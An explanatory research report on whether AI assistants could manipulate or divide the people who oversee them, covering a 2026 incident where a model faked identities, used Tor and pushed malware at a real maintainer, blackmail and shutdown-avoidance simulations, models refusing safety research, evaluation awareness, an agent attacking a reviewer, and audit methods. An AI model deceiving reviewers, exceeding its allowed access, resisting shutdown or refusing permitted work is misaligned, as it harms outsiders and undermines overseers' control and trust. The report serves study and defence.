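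Comparing the meaning of posts worked much better. This detector converts each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It found every campaign that pushed its story four times a day, even when half the channels posted in Russian and half in English. It did worse when the channels pushed a vague story once a day, each in its own voice. It still scored 0.87, but on average fewer than one of the ten channels it ranked most suspicious was fake. To catch eight of the ten fake channels, an analyst would also have had to flag about 17% of the genuine ones, or up to 32 channels. These false alarms included 30% of the channels devoted to alternative geopolitics, 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones.

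The detector failed almost completely in Antonakaki and Ioannidis's simulated Telegram, where a language model also played the ordinary channels. On their measure, these channels were about 40 times more alike in meaning than real ones, so the planted campaign no longer stood out. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that AI agents' descriptions of the same shape are more alike than people's, even before the agents interact. This is a serious problem for the review board, because all five members draft their messages with the same assistant. Similar wording in two members' messages may mean only that both used the assistant.

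A successful campaign can also be hard to tell apart from the people it persuades. In the simulation, some ordinary channels began to repeat the planted story, and the detector flagged many of them as members of the campaign. On the board, the detector might flag the lawyer for repeating a suspicion about the engineer that the assistant had suggested.

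## Have AI systems manipulated the people who check their work?

At least one AI system has. In July 2026, while being tested by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 invented several people and used them to press a software maintainer to approve malicious code. The maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. AISI published an account a week after discovering the incident.

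### The July 2026 incident

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, AISI tested how well current models could hack by running seven of them a total of 122 times on two cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must break into to find a protected piece of data. In 10 of the runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the 19 came from one long run, so they weren't 19 separate decisions to misbehave. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

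AISI had given the models internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, which normally block dangerous hacking. Nobody had told the models not to deceive outsiders. Some runs also had the wrong instructions. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that agents on the harder range received the prompt for the easier one. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), this put the network they needed off limits, and Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route anyway in seven of ten runs with flawed instructions. AISI suspects that nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules. But the wrong instructions can't fully explain the behaviour, because the model also misbehaved in some runs where it had the instructions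 it needed.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then wrongly concluded that a small open-source project called myNetwork would give it a way into the range. The model researched the project's developers, opened an account on the code-sharing site GitHub under a false identity, proposed a change that contained hidden malware, and emailed the developers posing as an ordinary user. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the attempt lasted 34 hours.

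Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, examined the proposed change and warned the maintainer that it was malicious. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model called the warning unfair. It altered the code to look harmless, said that the malicious part was left over from private testing, and kept asking for approval. A second fake account then joined the discussion, posing as a user who had reviewed the change and wanted it. According to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*, the model timed its fake endorsements to look like independent feedback.

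Demir did not know he was arguing with an AI. He told Reuters that the replies from the two accounts made him doubt his conclusion. He resolved that doubt by running the code in an isolated environment and examining it with help from Claude. The maintainer refused the change. The model was still pressing for approval when it used up its text budget, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

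AISI learned of all this on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Mythos 5 had been using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. Staff stopped every run within an hour and later reviewed more than 212,000 messages. They found no real-world harm, but AISI concedes that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

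The student, Demir, caught the model by testing the code, and the alarm caught it by reacting to traffic. Neither detection depended on recognising the model's fake accounts. As with XZ Utils, the social pressure became clear only once someone had a technical reason to look.

An AI reviewer might not have been safer. XenoSpectrum reports that in five of eight other Mythos 5 runs Anthropic examined, the model expected an AI to review its code and tried to plant instructions to sway the review.

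UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. It has since tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring, and changed how it designs tests, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low, citing uncertainty after several recent incidents in cyber tests.

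### How close did this come to dividing the reviewers?

Mythos 5 manufactured social pressure on a reviewer to get its code approved, which it thought would solve the exercise. There is no evidence that it planned to divide the people who oversee it. The maintainer could accept or refuse changes to a piece of software, and Demir was an outside developer who had spotted a problem with one of the changes. Neither had any authority over Mythos 5.

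The second fake account is the part of the incident that most resembles covert steering of conflict, because it was meant to discredit one human reviewer in front of another. If the maintainer had believed it, Demir would have seemed to be making false accusations, and the two might have fallen out without either knowing the real purpose of the quarrel. The maintainer sided with Demir, so Demir's only dispute was with the fake accounts.

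On the review board, an assistant could do the equivalent by answering the security officer's report on the changed files with messages from two invented engineers who both call it unfair. Even an officer who knew the log well might begin to waver, as Demir did. The board could protect itself by rereading the log, and it wouldn't need to find out who the engineers were first.

### Replaying the incident

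Anthropic and AISI each restarted the run from saved points to find out what would have changed its course. Neither let the models reach the real internet.

According to Bot Mutiny's summary, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from early points. That fell to 13% when Anthropic inserted a remark about possible harm to real people into the model's existing reasoning. Similar information made little difference later in the attack. Mythos 5 stopped on its own in 2% of replays from the middle or late stages, and in 5% when the transcript made clear that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggests that "momentum" had built up.

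In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI tested the same question by changing the model's notes. On a long task, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious change, replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider and that the internet was real. They ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, while another AI simulated the results of its actions. Separately, they gave the model the same notes and asked it direct questions about the maintainer.

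With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet even with all 16, it kept attacking, or preparing to attack, in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 runs. They find those three runs concerning, and a model that ignores such an instruction even occasionally is hard to trust. Still, the drop suggests that a plain prohibition restrained Mythos 5 far better than evidence that it was about to hurt someone.

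Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The gap between what the models said and what they did varied with the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models, including Mythos 5. If this carries over to other kinds of work, the review board would learn little by asking its assistant whether it would ever mislead the lawyer about the engineer.

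Mythos 5 often justified itself by saying that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid reason for this belief. The model argued, for instance, that a project whose owner used AI coding tools must be bait, and that dates in 2026 proved the setting was artificial, although it was 2026. They saw no clearly invalid reasons for the opposite conclusion. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the likely motive was to finish the task, but they did not have the information about the model's training that would confirm it. (Such reasoning could also mislead a monitor that reads it.)

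### A hundred simulated scenarios

To see whether the incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues had an AI write and simulate 100 hacking exercises. In each one, the model being tested had already failed several times and could be tempted to attack an outsider. They ran each exercise two to five times per model.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given when it held back |
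|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
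| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but the last column shows that GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it saw practical barriers. A more capable model with the same attitude might have gone ahead.

Delivering malicious code is also a narrow measure of manipulation. Opus 4.8 delivered it in only 8% of runs, but it created a fake identity in 27% and influenced a human reviewer in about 6%. These rates might have been higher if it hadn't run out of room to continue in 153 of the 200 runs. Someone worried about reviewers would want to know how often a model starts to deceive them, whether or not it delivers malicious code.

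### Why did newer Claude models attack less?

Anthropic and AISI agree that Claude models released after Mythos 5 behaved much better. In Anthropic's replays of the original incident, newer models began the attack between 0% and 13% of the time. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks improved alignment training may have contributed. But AISI notes that the newer models also reason more often that someone may be testing their alignment, which could make them behave better than they otherwise would.

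A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack because it believes nobody will get hurt, so a test could overstate how dangerous it is. A test could also understate the danger, because a model that thinks its own conduct is being tested may hold back. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its conduct was being tested in only 2% of the runs whose full reasoning AISI examined. GPT-6 Astra was extreme in suspecting a simulation, stating in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated.

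If Anthropic's audits are a guide, awareness of being tested could explain only part of the drop in attack rate from 60% of runs for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. Suppose that Mythos 5.1 would still attack in 60% of runs when it didn't suspect a test, and never when it did. It would then have to suspect a test in 99.5% of runs to bring its overall rate down to 0.3%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that reviewers in the audits, who had access to the model's internal workings, judged that awareness of a test shaped a real choice in 35% of Mythos 5.1's transcripts. That much suspicion would only have cut the attack rate to 39%.

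This calculation slightly favours Anthropic's explanation. The 35% comes from different tests, and AISI's repetitive hacking scenarios may have aroused much more suspicion. Both explanations could also be partly right. An experiment that changed only the model's belief about being tested would separate them better. cheema complains that Anthropic's latest system card reports how common this awareness is but includes little on how it changes behaviour. The figure for the newer Mythos 5.2 is 43%, so the problem has grown.

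OpenAI's models, however, got worse over the same scenarios, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) also found that Astra created fake identities. Astra's rate is hard to interpret because the model believed everything was fabricated, though its instructions still ruled out these targets.

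### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent publicly retaliated against a reviewer. The agent called itself MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, software for autonomous agents. It had proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library, and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change. The agent then published an article attacking him personally. Anthropic describes the article as an attempt to coerce him into reversing the decision.

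The agent's anonymous operator later said they had not ordered the article. But they had given the agent standing instructions to hold strong opinions and not to back down, so it is difficult to say how much of the hostility came from the model and how much from its instructions.

This conflict was in the open, since the article was public and plainly expressed resentment at the rejection. It still drew other people into the dispute. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. Such support could help an agent isolate a reviewer, especially if the other maintainers read the article before they heard the reviewer's version.

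### Blackmail and sabotage in simulations

The best-known earlier evidence comes from simulations that Anthropic published in June 2025. A model worked as an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from the company's emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

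Those rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because Anthropic built the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid the shutdown. All of these models are also old. In a version where Claude Opus 4 had to state whether it thought the situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and 7% of those where it stated that it was in a test.

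Blackmail makes an open threat, so it isn't covert steering. But in one run, Claude instead told the executive's wife about the affair in a message disguised as an automatic company alert, reasoning that the upheaval might delay the shutdown. This comes very close to the definition, because the model tried to start a dispute between two people to protect itself and hid both its authorship and its purpose. However, the wife had no authority over the model, and everyone involved was fictional. The run shows that a 2025 model could think of using a quarrel to distract an overseer, but it doesn't show how often one would do so unprompted.

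Anthropic repeated this kind of research in the summer of 2026, with simulations of models from six developers. Its researchers searched for serious misconduct, which is a good way to find out what models can do, but not how often they do it.

Other tests have found better behaviour. In a 2026 AISI study, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 worked as research assistants in a simulated AI company, where they had opportunities to sabotage safety research. AISI found no confirmed sabotage, although two of the Claude models often refused to help with safety research. An open refusal at least lets the people in charge know that the work has not been done. The study predates Mythos 5. AISI could also read the full reasoning of the Claude models but not of GPT-5, so it had less chance of noticing subtle sabotage by GPT-5.

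### What companies test

A company testing whether its model is manipulative has to measure both the model's tendency to manipulate and its skill at it, because a model may manipulate readily but badly, or well but only on request. The Google DeepMind experiments with Gemini 3 Pro measured both. Google DeepMind also added harmful manipulation to the risks covered by its safety framework in September 2025. OpenAI, by contrast, had dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks under its own framework that April, leaving the problem mainly to its usage rules.

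Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 has a section on malicious influence campaigns, according to the contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Tests of that kind usually measure whether a model will help a person run a campaign. A model could refuse every such request and still mislead a reviewer in pursuit of its own task, since nobody asked Mythos 5 to deceive anyone.

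A test of whether a model divides its overseers would need at least two people, real or simulated, who rely on the same model and can talk to each other. It would also need a decision that the model would gain from delaying. A model that gave each person an acceptable answer could pass a test with one person and fail this one.

None of the cases above involves an AI that set its human overseers against one another, but the searches that uncovered incidents like these cases were not designed to find that. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts, which found four cases of Claude models breaking into real outside systems and no others as serious. The scan's first stage searched for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, so it would have missed an assistant that told the lawyer one thing and the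 security officer another entirely within the company's own chat.

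## Can AI advice and AI-written messages change how people treat one another?

AI advice and AI-written messages can change how people treat one another, at least briefly. In experiments, flattering AI advice left people less willing to repair a quarrel, and slanted writing assistants shifted users' opinions. AI mediators have also calmed disputes. But in most of these experiments, the AI either could influence only one person or spoke to a whole group at once. Neither setup matches an assistant that privately advises each of the five members of the review board.

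### Advice about a quarrel

The final version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (March 2026) covers three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with an AI for eight turns. Some talked to a model that endorsed their actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and the rest talked to a model that disapproved. In the other two, people imagined themselves in the dilemma of someone whom online readers had judged to be in the wrong, then read a single reply.

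The table shows how far the flattered participants differed from the others on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dilemma, with the adviser labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The second experiment was largely a replication of the first by the same team. Participants trusted the reply more when they believed a person had written it, but flattery swayed them about equally either way. Therefore, telling the engineer that the advice comes from an AI would probably not protect them. The effects were smallest in the live chats about real conflicts, which are closest to the board's situation.

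The researchers also read messages that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. About 75% of those the AI had disapproved of apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those it had flattered. If two people in a quarrel did so at these rates, independently of each other, the chance that neither did would be about 6% after disapproval and 25% after flattery.

Some of this difference may have arisen because the disapproving AI made people more contrite than they would otherwise have been. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports a later experiment that used a neutral AI for comparison. Among 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic AI did not make them blame the other person more or make them worse at seeing that person's side. The experiment measured different things, so it was not a direct replication. People may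 also take a neutral answer as approval, as the earlier team found, which would hide part of the effect. Still, the two results are consistent if flattery mainly improves people's opinion of their own conduct and has less effect on their opinion of the other person.

The later team also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who discussed personal problems with a sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used a neutral one. The first group spent no less time with other people. The effect is small and concerns social life in general rather than any particular quarrel.

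### Drafts and suggested wording

In 2023 Hohenstein and colleagues published two experiments on suggested replies, the short ready-made answers that messaging apps offer. Using them made conversations faster and more positive, and partners rated each other as closer and more cooperative. But people thought worse of a partner they suspected of using them. Participants formed these suspicions themselves, so they may have been more likely to suspect a partner who already seemed cold. On the board, even a helpful AI draft of the engineer's apology could offend the lawyer if the lawyer guesses that the engineer didn't write it.

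Newer assistants write whole paragraphs. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write about political issues, then to edit an AI's version until it reflected their view. They changed the AI's text only 23% of the time. Another 10,017 people rated both versions without knowing which was which.

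On 100-point scales, the AI's help made writers seem 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme, but also 4.5 points friendlier and 3.7 points less angry. People whose own writing ranked near the bottom for confidence changed the most, gaining about 18 points on that scale. A tentative objection from the lawyer could therefore reach the engineer as a settled position. It is unclear whether this would inflame a dispute, because the message would also sound friendlier, and the study's participants wrote opinion pieces for strangers, not replies to a colleague.

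An assistant can also change what the writer thinks. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that favoured one side, and both their posts and their answers to a later survey moved towards that side.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci and colleagues, 2026) extended this work with two experiments on 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and standardised testing, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that attitudes shifted by roughly half a point on a five-point scale, and that they shifted even when people did not accept the suggested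 text. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people writing with an AI switch from recalling their own ideas to judging and elaborating on the AI's, which may be one reason for the shift.

If rejected suggestions can still change minds, the board's record also needs to include the ones the engineer ignored.

General warnings did not help. The lead researcher told Neuroscience News, in *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, that neither warning people beforehand nor debriefing them afterwards reduced the shift in their opinions. Röttger and colleagues' warnings also failed to make writers edit more or choose their own text more often. Specific, live disclosures worked much better in the experiment by Smith and colleagues, perhaps because they pointed to the persuasive sentence.

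These studies of slanted suggestions measured opinions about public issues. None tested whether an assistant can change someone's opinion of a colleague by suggesting how to finish a sentence such as "The security officer's proposal is".

### Groups with AI members

An AI can change the mood of a group that doesn't know it is there. Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, put 905 people into teams of three for ten-minute text discussions. In some teams, one or two members were AIs instructed to be either supportive or contrarian. Participants could barely tell AI teammates from human ones. They correctly identified an AI 31% of the time and mistook a human for an AI 28% of the time.

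People in teams with one contrarian AI felt less safe speaking up than people in all-human teams, by 0.67 standard deviations, and independent raters scored their discussions 0.86 standard deviations lower. A supportive AI improved the discussions by 0.59 standard deviations but did not make people feel safer. People improved their own answers more after working with a contrarian AI than after working with two humans, but in only one of the three tasks, which was ranking survival equipment. An unpleasant meeting can evidently still help people reach better answers, so low morale on the board wouldn't show that its oversight had got worse.

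In a September 2026 study, Chen and colleagues varied the share of AI agents in groups of 24. Over 40 rounds, members met in random pairs and described the same abstract shape, earning more when their descriptions matched. The researchers then measured how similar the final descriptions were in meaning, with a score of 1 for identical meanings.

| AI agents | Humans | Final similarity |
|---|---|---|
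| 0% | 24 | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 21 | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 16 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 12 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 6 | 0.73 |

A few agents helped the humans agree, apparently by adapting to them. When agents made up a third or half of the group, there were enough of them to pull people towards their wording but not enough to persuade them. When agents made up three-quarters of the group, the humans gave in, although they agreed less with the final description than people in groups with few agents did.

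Judging by the participant numbers, the researchers ran only one session for each share of agents, so one unusual group could explain any row. The share of agents also didn't determine the result by itself, since similarity rose to 0.73 when the researchers repeated the 33.3% session with a weaker model. The participants weren't in a dispute, and failing to agree meant only that they used different words for a shape. The board's assistant has no seat on the board, so none of the rows corresponds to it.

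### AI that reduces division

An AI system that receives opinions from every side of a dispute can also help people agree. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers described in 2024. Members of a small group write their opinions on a political question, and the AI drafts a statement it predicts they will all accept. They criticise the draft, and the AI revises it.

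*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes experiments with 5,734 people in total, in which participants preferred an AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The groups were also less divided afterwards. The revised statements gave minority views more than proportionate weight, which may have made them easier for dissenters to accept. But the participants were discussing public policy and had no quarrel to settle. Everyone also received the same statement, so the AI couldn't give two members conflicting accounts of the group's position.

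*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) tested a more heated situation, in which 164 people played an online seller quarrelling with a buyer over a refund, bad reviews and an apology. An AI mediated some of the disputes, an untrained person mediated others, and the rest had no mediator. The AI reduced negative emotion more than the human mediators did and more often suggested trade-offs. The study found weaker evidence that the AI helped the two sides find deals that suited both.

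The mediator in this experiment could see how much each side cared about each issue. The board's assistant has similar information about the members, and could use it to point out that the security officer and the lawyer nearly agree. But the buyer in every dispute was also an AI, so the experiment can't show whether two angry people would have calmed each other down.

### Advisers with hidden aims

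Sabour and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to discuss financial and emotional decisions with either a neutral AI or one with a hidden aim of steering them towards a harmful option. In the financial decisions, 62% of people who talked to the manipulative AI shifted towards the harmful option, compared with 36% of those who talked to the neutral one. In the emotional decisions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

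A second manipulative AI, which also had a list of psychological tactics, did no better than the first. An investigator might therefore find an instruction that states a goal but names no method. However, the experiment involved one person and one adviser, with no colleague who might have noticed that the advice was strange.

### How small biases accumulate

Suppose the engineer asks the assistant about a curt email from the lawyer. The assistant agrees that it was unfair, and the engineer deletes the apology from a draft reply. The lawyer notices that the reply is cold and asks the assistant about it, and the assistant says the engineer should have apologised. The lawyer copies in the chair on the next email. The engineer now has a real grievance, because the lawyer went over their head.

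The engineer and the lawyer have each heard a slightly one-sided account, acted on it and given the other something true to complain about. From then on, accurate information can keep the quarrel going. If the engineer asks again whether the lawyer is being hostile, even an unbiased assistant might have to say yes.

A small bias in an AI assistant's messages can grow as people respond to each other's hostility. Suppose each person returns 80% of the hostility in the other's last message, and the assistant's slant adds one point to every message. Hostility is then 1 point in the first message, 1.8 in the second and about 2.4 in the third, and it levels off at 5. In general, if people return a fraction *r* of the hostility they receive and the assistant adds *b*, hostility levels off at *b*/(1 − *r*). If the same two people returned only half, it would level off at 2 points. If they returned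 all of it, hostility would rise without limit.

At the 5-point level, four of the points are a response to what the other person actually did. An investigator who interviewed the engineer and the lawyer would therefore hear mostly legitimate complaints. If the assistant became neutral, the quarrel would continue, and hostility would take about three more messages to fall by half.

Direct conversation could interrupt the process. If the two also talked after each message, and each talk halved the accumulated hostility, the level would settle at about 0.8 points instead of 5. An assistant that slightly softened each message would likewise do more good over time than one would expect from any single message.

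The individual steps have some support. In the experiments on advice, flattered people apologised less and were about 13% more inclined to consult the same adviser again, which would give it more chances to add its slant. Hale and Gratch cite research in which people tend to meet anger with anger and become entrenched, though another study they cite found that people in a vulnerable position may not respond this way. In Chen and colleagues' description game, small adjustments added up to a large change in the group, although no single exchange was manipulative. But no experiment seems to have followed a dispute through all of these steps, and the 80% figure is only an assumption.

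### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested an AI that privately advises both sides of one dispute while pursuing a hidden aim. Several come close:

| Study | What it shares with the board | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| *Choose Your Agent* (2026) | Every player in a negotiation can use the same kind of AI help, and the others can't see who does | The AI's role is to advise, coach or act for its user |
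| *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) | Groups of five make a joint decision, some with an AI facilitator | The facilitator only structures the discussion |
| Hale and Gratch | The AI knows what both sides want | One side is an AI, and the mediator has no hidden aim |
| Smith and colleagues | The AI has a harmful hidden objective | Only one person takes part |

Nobody involved in a dispute read the chatbots' verdicts in Klem and Peters' test, so the test can't show what the engineer and the lawyer would do next.

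This research is especially hard to apply to colleagues who talk to each other directly. Most participants were strangers in short online sessions, or people who described a conflict to an AI while the other person was absent. Colleagues should be harder to divide because they can ask each other what an email meant and have to keep working together. But they also have old grievances, which an assistant with access to their messages could find.

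People might also talk directly to each other less. In another experiment in the sycophancy research, 592 people discussed a personal problem with an AI and then thought about raising it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic AI were more likely to feel that they had already talked about it enough. The effect was modest, at 0.26 standard deviations, and the experiment looked at talking to confidants, not opponents. If something similar happens in a quarrel, the assistant could weaken the main protection against its own bias, which is direct conversation between the two sides.

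Interviews in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) suggest that AI can either increase or reduce direct conversation between people. After an AI agent joined their team chats, some employees set up private chats without it for sensitive subjects. Such chats would give two reviewers somewhere to compare notes, but could also leave other colleagues out. One participant said people had stopped responding to requests for help because they assumed someone was handling the requests, when only the agent had replied.

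An experiment could settle some of this by giving pairs of people a dispute, assigning them a neutral or a divisive private adviser, and letting only half of the pairs talk directly. Researchers would need roughly 390 pairs with each adviser to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the drop in social satisfaction over three weeks. Testing whether direct conversation halves that effect would require about 3,100 pairs in each of the four conditions, or some 25,000 people.

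It would also mean trying to damage people's relationships. Researchers could limit the harm by using temporary teams and explaining the deception afterwards, but the members of such teams would have no shared history and little reason to reconcile.

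## What would comparing the AI's messages to different people reveal?

Comparing an assistant's messages to different people could reveal that it describes a colleague more harshly to one reader than to another. This would show a bias, but not the reason for it. The comparison adapts one of the signs that helped expose human agents. Some of the other signs have no equivalent for an AI.

| Sign of a human agent | Equivalent for an AI assistant |
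|---|---|
| Different stories for different listeners | Logged messages that an investigator can compare word for word |
| Sock puppets | Accounts that login and network records trace to one system |
| Police files and defectors | Stored instructions and written reasoning, if anyone kept them |
| Money or access without explanation | Permissions or computing time that nobody approved |
| Disputes that follow one person | Very weak, because the assistant is present in nearly every dispute |
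| A handler | None, if the AI pursues a goal of its own |
| A false passport | None, because the assistant has no past to check |

If someone kept both briefings, an investigator can compare what an AI assistant told the lawyer with what it told the security officer. Activists who heard different stories from the same person had to meet to compare them, remember what they had heard and trust each other's memory.

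### Auditing a summary against the transcript

A summary audit checks the assistant's account of a meeting against the transcript. It has four steps:

1. Before reading the summary, list what the transcript establishes, such as who proposed what and on which conditions.
2. Look for each of these facts in the summary and mark it as present, altered or missing.
3. Trace each sentence of the summary back to the transcript, marking hostile words that the speaker didn't use and motives that nobody expressed.
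4. Count the errors by the person they make look worse.

Suppose the engineer asked to see the configuration file before the board decided anything, and the summary reads, "The engineer again defended the system." The summary omits the request, "again" makes the engineer sound stubborn, and "defended" implies a motive. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) lists errors to check for in dialogue summaries, including missed turns, misattributed speakers and changed meanings.

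The first step matters because AI checkers are bad at noticing omissions unaided. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges on 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with a sound note and a copy containing one error. When the error was something added or altered, the judges scored the flawed copy lower in 79% to 94% of pairs. When it was an omission, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%, probably because an omission leaves no text to point to.

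Listing the facts first and then checking each one helped detect omissions. One method of this kind caught about 25% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. Another caught 37% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. *AbsenceBench* (2025) reports that models are worse at detecting omissions when there are fewer of them. This is a problem for the board because leaving out a single compromise offer could be enough to keep two members from agreeing. Human reviewers may do better. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, so a person should probably audit the most important meetings.

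In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) change one fact in the transcript, leave the summary as it is, and measure how much the probability a language model assigns to the summary drops. For example, if the officer offered to accept a 30-day restriction and the auditor changes this to 90 days, the probability should drop for a summary that mentions the offer and stay about the same for one that omits it. They tested the method on 80 matched pairs of meeting summaries and caution that its score depends on the wording as well as on whether the summary includes the fact.

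Honest summaries also treat people unequally. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) tested five models on debates in the European Parliament. Their summaries tended to leave out people who spoke in the middle of a debate, represent speakers of languages other than English less faithfully, and represent left-of-centre parties better. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not help, but summarising each speech separately and then combining the summaries reduced the bias against the middle speakers. If the security officer usually speaks halfway through the board's meetings, a summary may therefore omit the officer's arguments without anyone intending it.

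The audit needs a rate of innocent errors for comparison. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that most of the models it tested changed the framing of interviews and product reviews in about 15% of summaries, although those models are now old. Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues at Microsoft searched for questions that meeting assistants get wrong (*Evaluation-as-Search*, 2026). The failure rate ranged from 5.2% for GPT-5.2-chat to 15.3% for GPT-4.1-mini. Misattributed speakers made up 16% of the failures and mischaracterised intentions 4%. That is roughly one mischaracterised intention in 250 answers, even though the search concentrated on difficult questions. Several invented motives in a month, all attributed to the same board member, would therefore be hard to dismiss as ordinary error.

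### Comparing what different people heard

Cross-recipient comparison starts from an absent colleague and asks what the assistant told everyone else about them. To apply it to the security officer, an investigator would:

1. Choose the incidents before reading any messages, for example every agenda item on which the officer took a position.
2. Collect what the assistant told each of the other four members about the officer's part in each incident.
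3. Obtain a neutral summary of the same incident from a person or model that doesn't know who will read it.
4. Remove the readers' names, shuffle the texts, and have people or software score how bad each one makes the officer look.
5. Compare each reader's version with the neutral summary, one incident at a time.

With 40 incidents, this produces 200 texts. Two people who each spend three minutes on every text would need 20 hours in total. Software could do the scoring instead, but someone should test it for bias first. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) tested three programs that rate how positive a text is, using pairs of care records that were identical except for the person's gender. One program gave the two versions significantly different scores, so Rickman dropped it. The board could run the same test with texts that differ only in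 the member's name.

AI judges can also be stricter than people. Klem and Peters had two people and an AI judge assess whether chatbots had too readily accepted a narrator's slanted account of a quarrel. The two people found this in 31% and 36% of a sample of replies, and the AI judge in 53%. A judge that errs equally for all readers would not distort the comparison, but the board would have to check that its errors are equal.

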